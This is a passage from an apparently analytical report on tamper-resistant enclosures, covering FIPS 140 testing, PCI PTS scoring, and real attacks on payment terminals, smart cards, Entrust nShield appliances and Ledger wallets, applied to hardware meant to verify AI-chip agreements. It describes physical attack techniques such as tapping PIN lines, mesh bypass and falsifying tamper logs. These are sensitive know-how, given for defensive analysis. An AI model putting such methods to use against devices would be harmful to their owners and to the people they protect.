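The laboratory that tested the 4758 had wide discretion over which physical attacks to try. Smith and colleagues describe a "fairly open-ended suite" in which the laboratory would try as many methods as it could, so they had to anticipate as many as possible. This discretion is a strength because a fixed list of attacks would soon go out of date, but it also makes the result depend on the testers' skill and equipment. A Level 4 rating also gives no estimate of the time or money an attack would take, unlike the attack-potential scores used for payment terminals.

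Outsiders can check little of this. NIST publishes a security policy for each validated module, but Smith and colleagues explain that vendors commonly divide it into public and proprietary parts. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the tamper protection in IBM's or Private Machines' Level 4 devices, which they attribute to a habit of secrecy in hardware security. A bank can accept this because it trusts the certificate, but two rival states would each have to trust a laboratory's report about an enclosure whose important details they might not be allowed to see.

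FIPS 140-3 specifies some tests in detail. For Levels 3 and 4, Schaffer requires the tester to check the hardness of an enclosure or potting at the lowest and highest temperatures the module is expected to encounter in operation, storage and distribution. This prevents a vendor from passing with a resin that softens in a hot warehouse. To test erasure, the tester gives the command to erase the keys and then tries to use each one. The vendor must also explain why erasure finishes before an attacker could get at the keys, and bears the burden of proof.

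Trying to use an erased key would not reveal the traces that cold, radiation or imprinting can leave in memory, so the tester depends more on the vendor's explanation of why nobody could recover the key. The rules for environmental failure protection also let the vendor choose whether a module outside its normal range erases its keys or shuts down. Shutting down prevents errors but leaves the keys in place. Two modules with the same rating can therefore respond differently to cold.

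A larger omission in the older certificates is side channels, the leaks through power consumption and reply times described earlier. FIPS 140-1 had no clear rule for power analysis, although researchers had publicly shown that it worked. Smith and colleagues asked for either a test or a plain statement that the subject was out of scope. According to NIST, the main change in FIPS 140-3 was to introduce requirements for "non-invasive" attacks, which do not open the device.

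IBM's Level 4 certificates for its recent cards were issued under FIPS 140-2, before that change applied to them, and they list "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. IBM may well have built in defences, as it did with the power filter in the 4758, but the certificates do not show that they work. An accelerator would be difficult to test for such attacks because it draws hundreds of watts in patterns that depend on its workload, and its owner controls the power supply.

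FIPS 140-1 did not require the laboratory testing the IBM 4758 to attack its software the way it attacked the hardware. The standard required documents and a proof, but no free-form attempt to break in with malformed commands or badly timed power cuts. IBM had its own team attempt this and voluntarily submitted their analysis. Smith and colleagues suggested that the highest level should require such an attack in future.

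A certificate for a design does not show that a particular unit matches it. Smith and colleagues asked how an officer opening a box from the factory could know that the module inside was genuine, and how a factory could recognise an untampered module that came back for repair. IBM had ways to check, including keys it installed at the end of manufacturing, but the standard did not require any. NIST still notes that FIPS 140 has no requirements on a module's supply chain or on who owns the supplier, and leaves buyers to consider both. For chips under an international agreement, the supply chain would be a main worry, since a state could try to obtain chips before anyone had fitted the enclosure.

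NIST wrote the standard to protect sensitive but unclassified information, and gives "hackers, political activists, and economic competitors" as examples of adversaries. The stated goal is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. A state might gain a great deal by secretly removing the limits on thousands of accelerators, so an enclosure that met this goal for a bank could fail to meet it for an AI agreement. NIST also says that conformance to the standard "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

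### From FIPS 140-1 to FIPS 140-3

A working group from government and industry developed FIPS 140-1, which NIST published in 1994. The standard had to cover everything from low-value administrative data to data on which lives depend, in places ranging from guarded buildings to completely unprotected ones. The group set four levels so that buyers would not have to pay for more protection than they needed. From 1997, modules that the US government used had to be validated.

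FIPS 140-2 replaced the first version in 2001. NIST reviewed it five years later, but there was no consensus on a successor until ISO and IEC revised their international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, in 2012. That standard had developed from earlier versions of FIPS 140. FIPS 140-3, which NIST published in March 2019, takes most of its requirements from the 2012 text. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, supplies the tests, and NIST modifies both ISO/IEC standards through a series of special publications.

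ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the third edition of the international standard, replaced the 2012 edition in February. Its annex on test metrics for non-invasive attacks refers to ISO/IEC 17825, and a new annex covers secure development, manufacturing and operation. It also defines attestation, the function that AI proposals depend on most. These additions relate to several of the gaps that Smith and colleagues identified in 1999.

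A new ISO/IEC edition does not automatically change what a FIPS laboratory tests. FIPS 140-3 has a general clause that applies the latest edition of the documents it cites, but Schaffer's instructions specify the 2012 edition with its 2015 corrections. NIST also substitutes its own document for the annex on non-invasive attacks. Anyone who wanted to use the 2025 additions for AI hardware would have to check that the certificate covered them.

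The programme began accepting modules for FIPS 140-3 in September 2020. On 21 September 2026, it moved all remaining active FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list. Entrust says that existing systems may keep using these modules, while new systems should use modules validated to FIPS 140-3. The move was scheduled and does not imply that anyone had found a fault in the modules.

### How many modules hold Level 4?

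Petrie and Aarne did not name the four Level 4 devices they counted in April 2025, but four FIPS 140-2 certificates for products from IBM and Private Machines match the description. Two are for the IBM 4769 with different firmware, as recorded in sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* and *IBM 4769-001 Enterprise PKCS#11 HSM Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. The third is for the IBM 4770. The fourth, NIST's *Certificate #3932*, is for Private Machines' ENFORCER R1, which has a Level 4 enclosure. If these are the four that Petrie and Aarne counted, their count covers three hardware designs.

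By early December 2026, none of the four was among the 771 certificates on NIST's active list.

| Module | Certificate | Version | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4769 | 4079 | FIPS 140-2 | No longer active |
| IBM 4769 with PKCS #11 firmware | 4553 | FIPS 140-2 | No longer active |
| IBM 4770 with PKCS #11 firmware | 4558 | FIPS 140-2 | No longer active |
| ENFORCER R1 | 3932 | FIPS 140-2 | No longer active |
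| ENFORCER R2 | 5569 | FIPS 140-3 | Active; designed for Level 4 |

The ENFORCER R2 is the only module on the active list that can be linked by name to Level 4, and the link is weak. CyberSecTools' *Private Machines Inc*, a product directory entry, describes it as "engineered to meet" FIPS 140-3 Level 4, not as rated at that level. The active list can't confirm any module's level because it shows only vendor, name, type and date, and the level appears only in the module's own entry. Two hardware certificates, numbers 4987 and 5501, are listed without a vendor or name, so either could belong to a Level 4 device.

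Petrie and Aarne's statement was plausible when they made it but is now out of date. The IBM cards are physically the same as they were before September 2026, so their history is still evidence that a small enclosure can pass the hardest test in the standard, though this evidence comes from very few designs. A count of overall Level 4 certificates may also miss some good enclosures, because a module with Level 4 physical security but a lower rating in another area would not be counted.

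## What do payment terminals show about cheap protection in large numbers?

A shop's payment terminal resembles an AI chip enclosure in ways that a bank's HSM does not. Manufacturers have to build terminals in large numbers, at a price small shops can afford, and cannot watch them once they are on shop counters. The card industry also runs an approval scheme that scores the effort an attack would take.

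### What a terminal protects, and from whom

In a chip-and-PIN payment, the customer inserts a bank card and types a PIN. The terminal passes the PIN to the card's chip, which checks it, and the card sends its details to the terminal. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) explains that on British cards these details included a copy of the magnetic stripe, which banks kept for compatibility with older machines. Someone who recorded the PIN and the stripe data could make a counterfeit card and withdraw cash in a country that had not adopted chip cards. The terminal may also hold keys that protect its messages to the bank.

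Shop owners and their staff can handle a payment terminal at any time. Customers sometimes have it long enough to tamper with it, and fraudsters have posed as service engineers to gain access to one. The merchant chooses the terminal from a list that the banks approve, but the terminal is meant to protect the customer, who has no say in the choice. Drimer and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because European banks routinely accused customers who complained of fraud of negligence or even complicity. The owner of an AI chip would likewise buy and house an enclosure meant to reassure someone else.

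### Switches and partial meshes

IBM could wrap the 4758 on every side, with only a single flat cable coming out, but a payment terminal needs a keypad, a screen and a card slot that customers can reach. Its designers therefore protect some parts much better than others. Drimer and colleagues took apart two of the most widely used terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which by then belonged to Verifone.

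In the i3300, one whole layer of the circuit board is a dense mesh that detects drilling from the rear. A switch triggers the alarm if someone separates the two halves of the plastic case, and a three-sided wall of mesh protects the switch. Four contacts under the top shell detect removal of the keypad panel. A conductive ring connected to the battery surrounds each contact, presumably to stop an attacker from holding the contact closed by injecting a conductive liquid. A coarse mesh and a block of potting protect the processing module.

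The Dione is simpler. Its maker sealed the case ultrasonically at seven joints and fitted a pad that detects opening, but nothing detects drilling through the back. The processor and keypad share one block of potting, which makes it hard to record key presses as they pass between them.

The team judged that both terminals protected their stored cryptographic keys fairly well. But neither gave the same protection to the wire that carried the customer's PIN between the card reader and the processor.

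### A paperclip and a needle

The team bought two of each terminal online for under $20 apiece, one to take apart and one to attack. The wire to the card reader was a good target because it carried unencrypted data.

The i3300 has a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards, and the shopkeeper can open it without setting off an alarm. The mesh layer would have detected drilling there, but the attackers didn't need to drill because the circuit board already had holes a millimetre across, some of them for sockets that the manufacturer had not fitted. They pushed a bent paperclip through a gap in the compartment wall and reached the bank card's data signal, leaving no mark on the outside. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8-millimetre hole in the back and pushed a 4-centimetre needle into a connector.

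Attaching either tap took minutes with some practice. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a question-and-answer page by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, says the recording requires equipment costing a couple of hundred pounds and some experience of digital design. A recorder that fit inside the i3300's compartment could store thousands of transactions. The team repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the tamper detection.

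They described a second attack, which they had not built. A fraudster would slide a thin, flexible circuit into the card slot, between the card and the reader's contacts, to transmit the data passing between them. This "shim" would avoid every tamper sensor in the terminal and would not need help from anyone in the shop. The team found it hard to think of a countermeasure that would fit in a small, cheap device.

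Encrypting the PIN sent to the card would have defeated a simple tap. British banks had chosen cheaper cards that did not support this, which the team estimates saved them perhaps $1 a card over 70 million accounts. Better cards would not have fully solved the problem, because the message a card sends at the start of a payment to show whether it can handle an encrypted PIN was unsigned on eight of the 15 cards the team examined. An attacker who could alter the signal as well as read it could therefore make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted.

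The designers of each module seem to have done their jobs competently. An insider who had worked on a closely related product told Drimer and colleagues that the individual modules met or exceeded industry best practice, but that nobody had explained to their designers how each module fitted into the security of the whole system. The core specifications for EMV, the chip-card system, ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing and 810 from Visa. The team proposed a public document of a few pages that would list the data crossing each protected boundary and state who was responsible for guarding it.

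An AI accelerator has many more connections to memory, neighbouring chips and the network than a payment terminal does. An enclosure could protect a guarantee processor's attestation key but still expose the wires that processor uses to monitor the accelerator. Someone who altered the signals on those wires would get genuine signatures on false reports.

### How the terminals passed their evaluations

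Both terminals had Visa's approval. To get it, a terminal had to meet one of four conditions:

- defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal;
- it would detect the insertion of a bug that steals PINs;
- inserting such a bug would take more than ten hours;
- inserting such a bug would cost more than $25,000.

According to Drimer and colleagues, neither terminal met any of them. The i3300 had also passed an evaluation for APACS, the British banks' trade association. To pass, it had to resist the addition of any PIN-tapping device.

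The team blames the evaluation system more than any single laboratory. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so a cheap, lenient laboratory will attract business. Visa and government agencies license the laboratories, but the team knew of no agency that had withdrawn a licence. The team also thinks the requirements may have been impossible to meet. If no cheap terminal can keep out a shim, a strict laboratory would have had to fail every product, and the banks had an incentive to pretend the card slot could be defended.

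The i3300's approval was also weaker than it sounded. APACS described the terminal as evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international framework for assessing product security that is run by government-appointed bodies. GCHQ, the British agency responsible, told the team that the terminal had been "evaluated" but not "certified". Certification would have required a public report and oversight by a government body. Instead, APACS had approved the terminal on its own, using a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated". Sellers of FIPS 140 products can mislead buyers in the same way with the word "compliant".

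The team had sent its findings to the companies and agencies in November 2007, three months before the broadcast. Ingenico did not answer the team's questions, and Verifone referred them to APACS, Visa and GCHQ. Visa never acknowledged the paper, although the team could see that it had downloaded a copy. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw either terminal. It argued that tampering was harder than the team described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that the number of compromised terminals in Britain was "minimal".

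The demonstration in a working shop addresses the first of these points fairly well, but there is less evidence on how often criminals tampered with terminals. Shell withdrew chip-and-PIN terminals from its British fuel stations in 2006 after a fraud involving altered terminals, and used magnetic stripes again for some months. A follow-up article, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009), cites a conviction for £2 million of fraud through terminal tampering, with the potential for a further £16 million. Losses from counterfeit British cards totalled £169.8 million in 2008, so this was a serious crime but a small part of the whole. Because a good tap is designed to leave no trace, nobody outside the industry could tell how many altered terminals went undetected.

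### Scoring an attack

The card industry now tests terminals under PCI PTS, a scheme run by the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council. The scheme uses attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and samples that an attack needs. The Council accepts that someone with enough time and effort can defeat virtually any physical barrier, so the testing laboratory has to estimate how much effort it would take to defeat a particular terminal.

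The score has two parts. Identification is the work of finding an attack and showing that it succeeds. Initial exploitation is the work of using the finished method on a terminal in service. The table shows some of the minimum scores from version 6.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *PIN Transaction Security (PTS) Point of Interaction (POI) Modular Security Requirements* (2022).

| Attack | Minimum for both parts together | Minimum for initial exploitation |
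|---|---|---|
| Extract the keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Plant a bug that records PIN key presses | 26 | 13 |
| Work out a PIN from sound, radio emissions or power use | 26 | 13 |
| Extract the keys that protect card data | 26 | 13 |
| Alter the chip reader to obtain sensitive data | 20 | 10 |
| Change the screen prompts to trick a customer into revealing a PIN | 18 | 9 |
| Read magnetic-stripe or contactless card data | 16 | 8 |

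The best attack a laboratory can find on a terminal's keypad must score at least 26 points in total and at least 13 for exploitation. If that attack scores 15 for identification and 12 for exploitation, the terminal fails despite the total of 27. The exploitation minimum prevents a vendor from relying on the difficulty of inventing an attack that is easy to repeat.

The chip reader's minimums of 20 and 10 would apply to the tap on the i3300, for example. For identification, the attacker needed two samples at under $20 each, and took one apart to learn the layout. The attacker also needed ordinary electronics costing a couple of hundred pounds and some experience of digital design. Exploitation was easier still, since the tap could be fitted in minutes with a paperclip and required no further samples. Laboratories take the points for each factor from a companion volume of test requirements,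 but every factor here is near the bottom of its range, so the attack seems unlikely to reach either minimum.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS POI Security Requirements Technical FAQs for use with Version 6* (2022) requires laboratories to score technically simple attacks, such as listening to a standard USB or Ethernet connection, only on time and expertise, not on equipment. This presumably stops a vendor from adding points for expensive tools that an attacker would not need.

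For AI chips, the score for exploitation matters more than the total. A state that wanted to open thousands of accelerators would do the identification work once but the exploitation work every time. Petrie and Aarne found the exploitation effort difficult to estimate, and PCI PTS at least requires a laboratory to score it. However, the score covers the first terminal that an attacker exploits, and a team opening its thousandth would have had a lot of practice. The points also do not translate directly into money.

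The method is also used outside payments. Europe's cybersecurity certification scheme has its own guide, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which testers of AI enclosures could use as a starting point.

### What terminals must do now

PCI PTS is stricter in one respect than FIPS 140 Level 3, which requires a response only when someone opens a cover or door. Under version 6.1, a terminal must immediately stop working and erase its sensitive data if someone penetrates it. The Council lists drills, lasers, solvents, splitting the case and going in through ventilation openings among the methods to guard against. A vendor cannot substitute a very hard case for tamper response, even if the case alone would achieve the required score. Having to guard ventilation openings would make it harder to cool an accelerator by letting air through its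 enclosure.

Several rules in version 6.1 address the weaknesses found in 2008, whether or not the study prompted them. To guard against shims, the card slot must not have room for both a card and a foreign object. If a PIN travels unencrypted to the card reader, its whole path must lie in a protected area. Version 6 also added an appendix on "Domain-Based Asset Flow Analysis" to the test requirements. This sounds much like the tracing of data across boundaries that Drimer and colleagues had asked for.

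The chip reader still has a lower minimum than the keypad, although a bug in either can reveal a PIN. The Council says it weighs the benefit of each requirement against the cost of designing and making terminals, and that it aims to reduce fraud and limit its consequences, not to eliminate it. This is reasonable for banks, which can refund a customer or block a card. An AI agreement could also tolerate some compromised chips, but only if inspectors knew roughly how many there were.

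The current version of the requirements is 7.0. Malone (2025), in *Just Published*, announced it on 29 May 2025 with 59 changes, including a minimum effective strength of 128 bits for the terminal's own security keys. Under another change, a terminal no longer has to erase certain secret keys after tampering if extracting them would destroy the processor that uses them and the system has forward secrecy, meaning that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages.

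This exception makes sense for a payment terminal, because a thief who destroys the processor to get its key cannot use that key to decrypt past payments, and no more customers will use the terminal. The same exception would be dangerous for an AI chip's attestation key, because that key's value comes from future use, and a state could destroy one accelerator to get it.

### Before the shop and after the approval

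A terminal may also be altered before it reaches the shop. Version 6.1 includes requirements for manufacturing and shipping that apply until someone loads the first payment keys. After that, the bank that handles the merchant's payments and the bank's agents are responsible.

It is less clear how closely anyone checks these requirements. According to a Grant Thornton analysis, version 5 brought manufacturing and supply-chain security into the scope of laboratory testing. But in version 6.1, the Council describes the life-cycle information that vendors must supply as "not currently validated". For AI chips, that would leave much the same gap as FIPS 140 does.

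Approvals expire because attackers improve. Under version 6, approval of a terminal's firmware (its built-in software) lasts at most three years and cannot outlast the approval of the device. Hardware approvals expire much later, and the Council has changed their expiry dates.

| Version | New approvals | Existing device approvals expire |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Closed | 30 April 2027, extended from April 2026 |
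| 6 | Closed on 30 June 2026 | April 2032, extended from April 2031 |
| 7 | Open | Later than version 6 |

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2025) gave vendors a year of overlap to adapt their designs to version 7. The Council's *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025) cites a shortage of technicians, limited supplies of hardware and the difficulty of upgrading terminals built into other machines as reasons for extending version 5. The Council concedes that older terminals may resist some newer attacks less well, but does not expect one more year to increase the risk materially.

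Ingenico's *How PCI PTS v7 Will Impact Merchants and Payment Providers* (2026) says a device approval lasts about 10 to 12 years and argues that running an older version is not in itself a security weakness. Ingenico has an interest in arguing this because it sells terminals of several generations. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?*, each payment brand decides whether merchants may keep buying or using devices after their approval expires.

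The payment industry has every terminal on an approved list and has commercial power over merchants, but it still struggles to replace its hardware on schedule. The parties to an AI agreement would find this harder, because if someone published an attack on an accelerator enclosure, the chips would still work for their owner, who would have little reason to replace the hardware quickly.

### Numbers and price

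Drimer and colleagues wrote in 2008 that some possible fixes would require the British industry to reprogram "hundreds of thousands" of terminals, and that more than 200 types were on sale in Europe. Their $20 terminals were second-hand, so that price is not evidence of what a new one cost to make. But every merchant had to be able to afford a terminal, and manufacturers still included tamper switches, meshes, potting and a battery-backed alarm. Tamper response in itself is therefore not unusual or limited to expensive HSMs.

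The terminals are weaker evidence that cheap protection can withstand a determined owner. The team did the first open evaluation of any of those 200 types and defeated the protection on both products it examined. Later terminals must meet tougher rules, but their makers designed them to resist criminals who expect to profit from each terminal. The makers also had an easier engineering problem, since a terminal does not need to shed hundreds of watts of heat and its data line is slow enough to record with hobbyist equipment.

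Large numbers help the defender only if each additional unit takes real effort to break. A fraudster who wants to tap a thousand terminals has to get into a thousand shops, whereas a state's accelerators might all be in one building. If breaking an accelerator chip took ten minutes, as the paperclip attack might have taken on a terminal, one technician could break 10,000 chips in about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

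## How have attackers got inside protected devices?

The Cambridge team that tapped payment terminals bypassed the protected parts. Other attackers have gone through the barrier or opened it without leaving a trace. Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) surveys the methods known at the time and the defences against them, drawing on experience of designing the IBM 4758.

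### Ways through a barrier

In many physical attacks, the attacker first removes material to expose the circuits without setting off a sensor, then attaches a probe to read signals or inject new ones. Weingart compares several ways of removing material.

| Method | Advantage to the attacker | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Knife or other hand tool | Allows extremely delicate work | Depends on the attacker's dexterity |
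| Mechanical cutting | Fast and precise | Gives little feedback, so cuts often go too deep; the sensors may detect a metal cutter |
| Water jet | Stays sharp, and pure water does not conduct electricity | The equipment is usually very large |
| Laser | Shares many of the water jet's advantages | Can produce a lot of heat |
| Solvent or acid spray | Removes coatings and potting cleanly | The liquid may conduct electricity and cause a short circuit |

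Weingart says a knife is more effective than it looks. Probes range from ordinary laboratory clips to beams of electrons or light that read memory cells directly. An infrared laser can reach the cells through the back of a chip, because silicon is transparent to infrared.

Weingart also considers shaped charges, small explosives that can pierce a package at up to about 7.6 kilometres a second. At that speed, a charge would pierce 10 centimetres in about 13 microseconds, whereas the sensors that Petrie and Aarne suggest for AI chips react in about a millisecond. An attacker who destroyed the erasure circuit this way might have between a few seconds and a minute to restore power to the memory before its contents decayed. The blast could well ruin an accelerator, but a state that wanted only the attestation key might accept the loss.

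Attackers can exploit a device's memory as well as its barrier. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson describes a security module that had used the same master keys for years. When it was next powered up, about 90 per cent of the relevant memory bits took on the old keys' values, which was enough to recover the keys. Memory chips also vary unpredictably in how long they keep data without power. A product might pass a test with one make of chip and fail with the same make bought a year later, so the maker of an AI enclosure would have to keep testing its memory throughout production.

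### The DS5002FP and its outside memory

Markus Kuhn's 1998 attack on the DS5002FP required no cutting. The DS5002FP was a security microcontroller, a small processor with built-in protection, made by Dallas Semiconductor. Companies used it widely and considered it highly secure. It kept its program in an ordinary memory chip outside its own package and encrypted everything that passed between the two, using a key that stayed inside the processor.

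The processor encrypted one byte at a time, so each byte had only 256 possible values, and it could not check that a byte came from the original program. Kuhn supplied his own bytes in place of the memory chip's. He did not know which instruction each would decrypt to, but he could watch what the processor did next. When a combination of bytes made it send a value to its output pins, he could vary one byte, watch the output change and work out how the processor decrypted bytes at that address. Eventually he knew enough to write a short encrypted program that made the processor output its protected contents, without ever finding the key.

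Kuhn did this in a student laboratory in under three months, with a personal computer and about $300 of other equipment. The chip's designers had not considered this kind of attack, and earlier studies of its security had not covered it. Both had treated the outside memory as something an attacker might read, but one could also write to it. An AI enclosure with any memory or data link outside the barrier would have to authenticate incoming data as well as encrypt it.

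### Through the mesh on a smart card

Early smart cards had little protection beyond the small size of their circuits. Pirates who wanted to forge satellite television cards learned to dissolve the packaging and place fine needles on the chip. In 1986 a salesman told Anderson, who then worked in banking, that smart cards must be secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million, but Anderson did not believe him.

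The chipmaker STM responded in 1995 by building a tamper mesh into the top of the chip. A sensor line zigzagged across the surface, and if someone had broken or shorted it, the chip overwrote its keys as soon as it received power.

Attackers got through the mesh with a focused ion beam workstation, which can cut a chip and deposit new metal or insulator on it with a precision of tens of nanometres. They worked while the chip was switched off, so the mesh was inactive. They used the beam to make a tiny insulated passage through the mesh to a wire underneath and bring a contact to the surface. *Tamper Resistance* shows an ST16 smart card prepared this way, with a contact for reading its internal data lines.

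These machines are expensive, but Anderson reports that many university laboratories have one and that anyone can rent one for about $100 an hour. Skilled reverse engineers are now scarce, but a state would have no trouble finding both the engineers and the machines.

The IBM 4758 avoided this weakness by keeping its mesh live on battery power, but attackers can defeat a live mesh too. IBM's earlier µABYSS design used wire set in epoxy, and Anderson notes that an attacker could slowly wear away the epoxy with sand to expose the wires, then connect a bypass around them. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose a battery-powered chip in the Vasco Digipass 270, which generates passwords for bank customers. Anderson takes this as proof that good laboratory technique can defeat wires in epoxy while the circuit is running. The 4758's membrane is harder to attack because its conductors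 are camouflaged.

How much an attacker gains from opening one chip depends on how the designers distributed the keys. Pay-TV cards often shared a universal key, so breaking one card let pirates make many counterfeits, whereas breaking a bank card exposes only one account. AI chips that each had their own attestation key would be closer to bank cards, so a state would have to repeat the physical attack on every chip it wanted to free from the rules.

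### The Entrust nShield appliances

In 2025 researchers at Google found a series of flaws in Entrust's nShield Connect XC, nShield 5c and nShield HSMi. Each of these HSMs is an appliance, a complete computer in a box that other machines reach over a network. A separate card inside the box, which Entrust calls the embedded HSM, holds the keys. The appliance therefore has an outer barrier around the computer and an inner one around the card.

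The outer barrier relied partly on tamper evidence. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-59703 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, an attacker could remove the tamper label and all the fixing screws without damaging the box, so an inspector would find no sign of entry. The entry gives no cost, but removing a label and some screws presumably costs little.

The appliance contained a chassis management board with a connector meant for testing. This connector gave the intruder debugging access and greater control over the appliance, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025). NIST records that the intruder could also make lasting changes to the board's firmware and influence how the appliance started up. Someone who already had full control of the appliance's operating system could change that firmware without authentication, according to GCVE's *GHSA-w5fv-rcj5-pmj9*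 (2025).

An attacker could also get in without opening the box. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59705* (2025) describes how an attacker could reactivate a USB port by inserting a probe into the chassis during start-up. NIST's *CVE-2025-59701* reports that the appliance's disk was unencrypted, so an intruder with enough access could read and alter its contents.

The intruder could also alter the appliance's record of tampering. NIST reports that someone with access to the internal components and elevated privileges could falsify tamper events. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-59696* describes a related flaw that let an attacker modify or erase tamper events through the management board. An inspector would normally check both the label and the electronic log, and the same intruder could defeat both.

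On the standard severity scale, the debugging access scores 9.8 out of 10 and erasing the tamper record scores 3.2. That ranking may suit a company worried about hackers taking over its equipment. But for an inspector who visits an AI data centre once a year, a false tamper record could be the more serious flaw, because the inspector would have little other evidence of tampering.

Entrust published an advisory on 28 August 2025, and the database entries followed on 2 December. Entrust stresses in *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) that the testers did not reach the embedded card or its keys, and that the flaws do not let anyone run unauthorised code on the card. An attacker would need time and physical access, and Entrust had received no reports of anyone using the method against a customer. A software update blocks the USB route, and new units come with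 it installed.

The inner barrier served its main purpose, since a thief who opened the box would still not have the keys. But the outer computer handles communication between the card and the network, so an intruder who controlled that computer could presumably interfere with what the card received and with what users saw of its replies. Entrust offers assurance about the keys and the code on the card, but less about whether the equipment around the card can be trusted.

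A bank mainly needs to protect its keys, so it makes sense to spend the money on the inner barrier. An AI chip enclosure would need an outer barrier of similar quality, because the guarantee processor must also monitor what the accelerator actually does. The nShield case also suggests keeping the tamper log inside the innermost barrier and signing it with the attestation key. Otherwise, an intruder who gets through the outer barrier can rewrite the log.

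Entrust also points out that it designed these products for physically secure rooms, as FIPS 140 and other standards require, which is a reasonable answer for its customers. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn made a similar point about an older bank HSM, the VISA security module. They wrote that banks tolerated its weakness to dishonest engineers because the banks watched the computer room and controlled service visits closely. Anderson and Kuhn were more worried about applications in which an opponent has unsupervised access to many units. A state that owns AI chips also controls the room, the cameras and the guards, so the enclosure would have to work without relying on them.

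### Implants in Ledger wallets

Attackers can also tamper with a device before it reaches its owner. In October 2026, the French company Ledger confirmed that someone had put spying components inside some of its hardware wallets, small devices that store the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency.

A Ledger wallet keeps its keys in a secure chip. During setup it displays a 24-word recovery phrase, which the owner writes down in case the device breaks. Anyone who has the phrase can recreate the keys. To be displayed, the phrase has to leave the chip and travel along ordinary wires to the screen.

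The hardware researcher Joe Grand had taken apart an earlier version of the implant and, in *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (2026), reported finding a small processor attached to those wires. It recognised the shapes of the letters as the chip sent them to the screen, then passed the words to a mobile-phone modem with its own embedded SIM. To make room, the attackers had fitted a smaller battery and altered the charge gauge so that it always read 100 per cent. The antenna was a hand-wound coil of wire 8 centimetres long. Judging by Grand's parts list, the electronics were fairly cheap, but fitting them into a pocket-sized device took skill.

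Grand warned Ledger in March 2026 after examining wallets from unauthorised online sellers. The usual advice was to buy from Ledger or an authorised shop. However, Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, reports that the October implants were in wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller in Southeast Asia. Thieves emptied about 315 accounts linked to CryptoBilis devices, taking cryptocurrency worth around $102 million by one estimate. Zorz (2026), in *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft*, gives a lower figure.

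A German customer then found implants in two wallets from MediaMarkt, a large electronics chain. The chain's operator stopped selling Ledger devices across Europe, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *MediaMarkt Halts Ledger Sales Over Seed-Phrase Implant*. Stone (2026) reports in *Ledger Tampered Wallets Hit Berlin as Probe Reaches Dubai* that by 18 November Ledger had confirmed altered devices in Berlin and was examining two from Dubai.

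It is still unclear where the attackers gained access to the wallets. Ledger suggested that resellers might have bought stock from illegitimate sources or resold returned devices. The German customer disputed this, because a shop employee had told him that his wallets were new and that returns went back to Ledger. He thought the attackers had got into Ledger's own supply chain. Ledger maintains that no case involves a device from its website.

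Ledger also says that its chip and software have no flaw, and this appears to be correct. *Tampered Ledger* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that the company's security laboratory found the implant changed neither the firmware nor the transactions that owners approved. A software check could therefore confirm that the chip was genuine without detecting the implant beside it. Similarly, a valid signature from an AI chip's attestation key would not reveal extra parts added outside the area that the sensors cover.

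Grand mentions an older attack on wallets from Ledger's competitor Trezor, in which criminals replaced the processor with an unlocked one running their own code. A factory-installed key and certificate, like those in IBM's cards, should expose such a replacement, but they would not expose the Ledger implant, because the original chip was still in place and working. IBM ships its cards with the mesh already armed, which offers some protection against both attacks.

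The German customer was the victim of the implant and had good reason to look for it, but he used his first wallet for about two months before he read the news and opened it. A state that had fitted implants to its own AI chips would not look for them, so outside inspectors would have to. Ledger advises owners to compare the inside of a wallet with reference photographs. To do the same with a sealed AI enclosure, an inspector might have to destroy a sample or rely on X-rays.

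### Why has nobody published a break of a Level 4 enclosure?

None of these cases involves a current enclosure with a FIPS 140 Level 4 rating, and as of 2025 Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of one. Supporters of AI chip enclosures could take this as evidence that the best enclosures work. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the public would be to learn of a break if one were possible.

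A simple calculation shows the effect. Let *q* be the probability, before considering the published record, that a skilled team could break a particular enclosure. Let *p* be the probability that, if so, someone would have done it and published by now. If nobody has published a break, the probability that the enclosure is breakable falls to

*q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*)

If *q* is 50 per cent and *p* is 80 per cent, the absence of a published break is substantial evidence, because it reduces the probability from 50 to about 17 per cent. If *p* is instead 20 per cent, the probability falls only to about 44 per cent. These values are illustrative, but there are several reasons to think *p* is low for Level 4 devices.

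Few researchers have Level 4 modules to test, because only a handful of designs exist and their makers sell them mainly to banks and other large organisations. Second-hand units are unreliable because the tamper response may trigger during delivery. Anderson's group bought cryptographic modules on eBay and found them "dead on arrival". A failed attack also wipes the module, so a team would need many to practise on.

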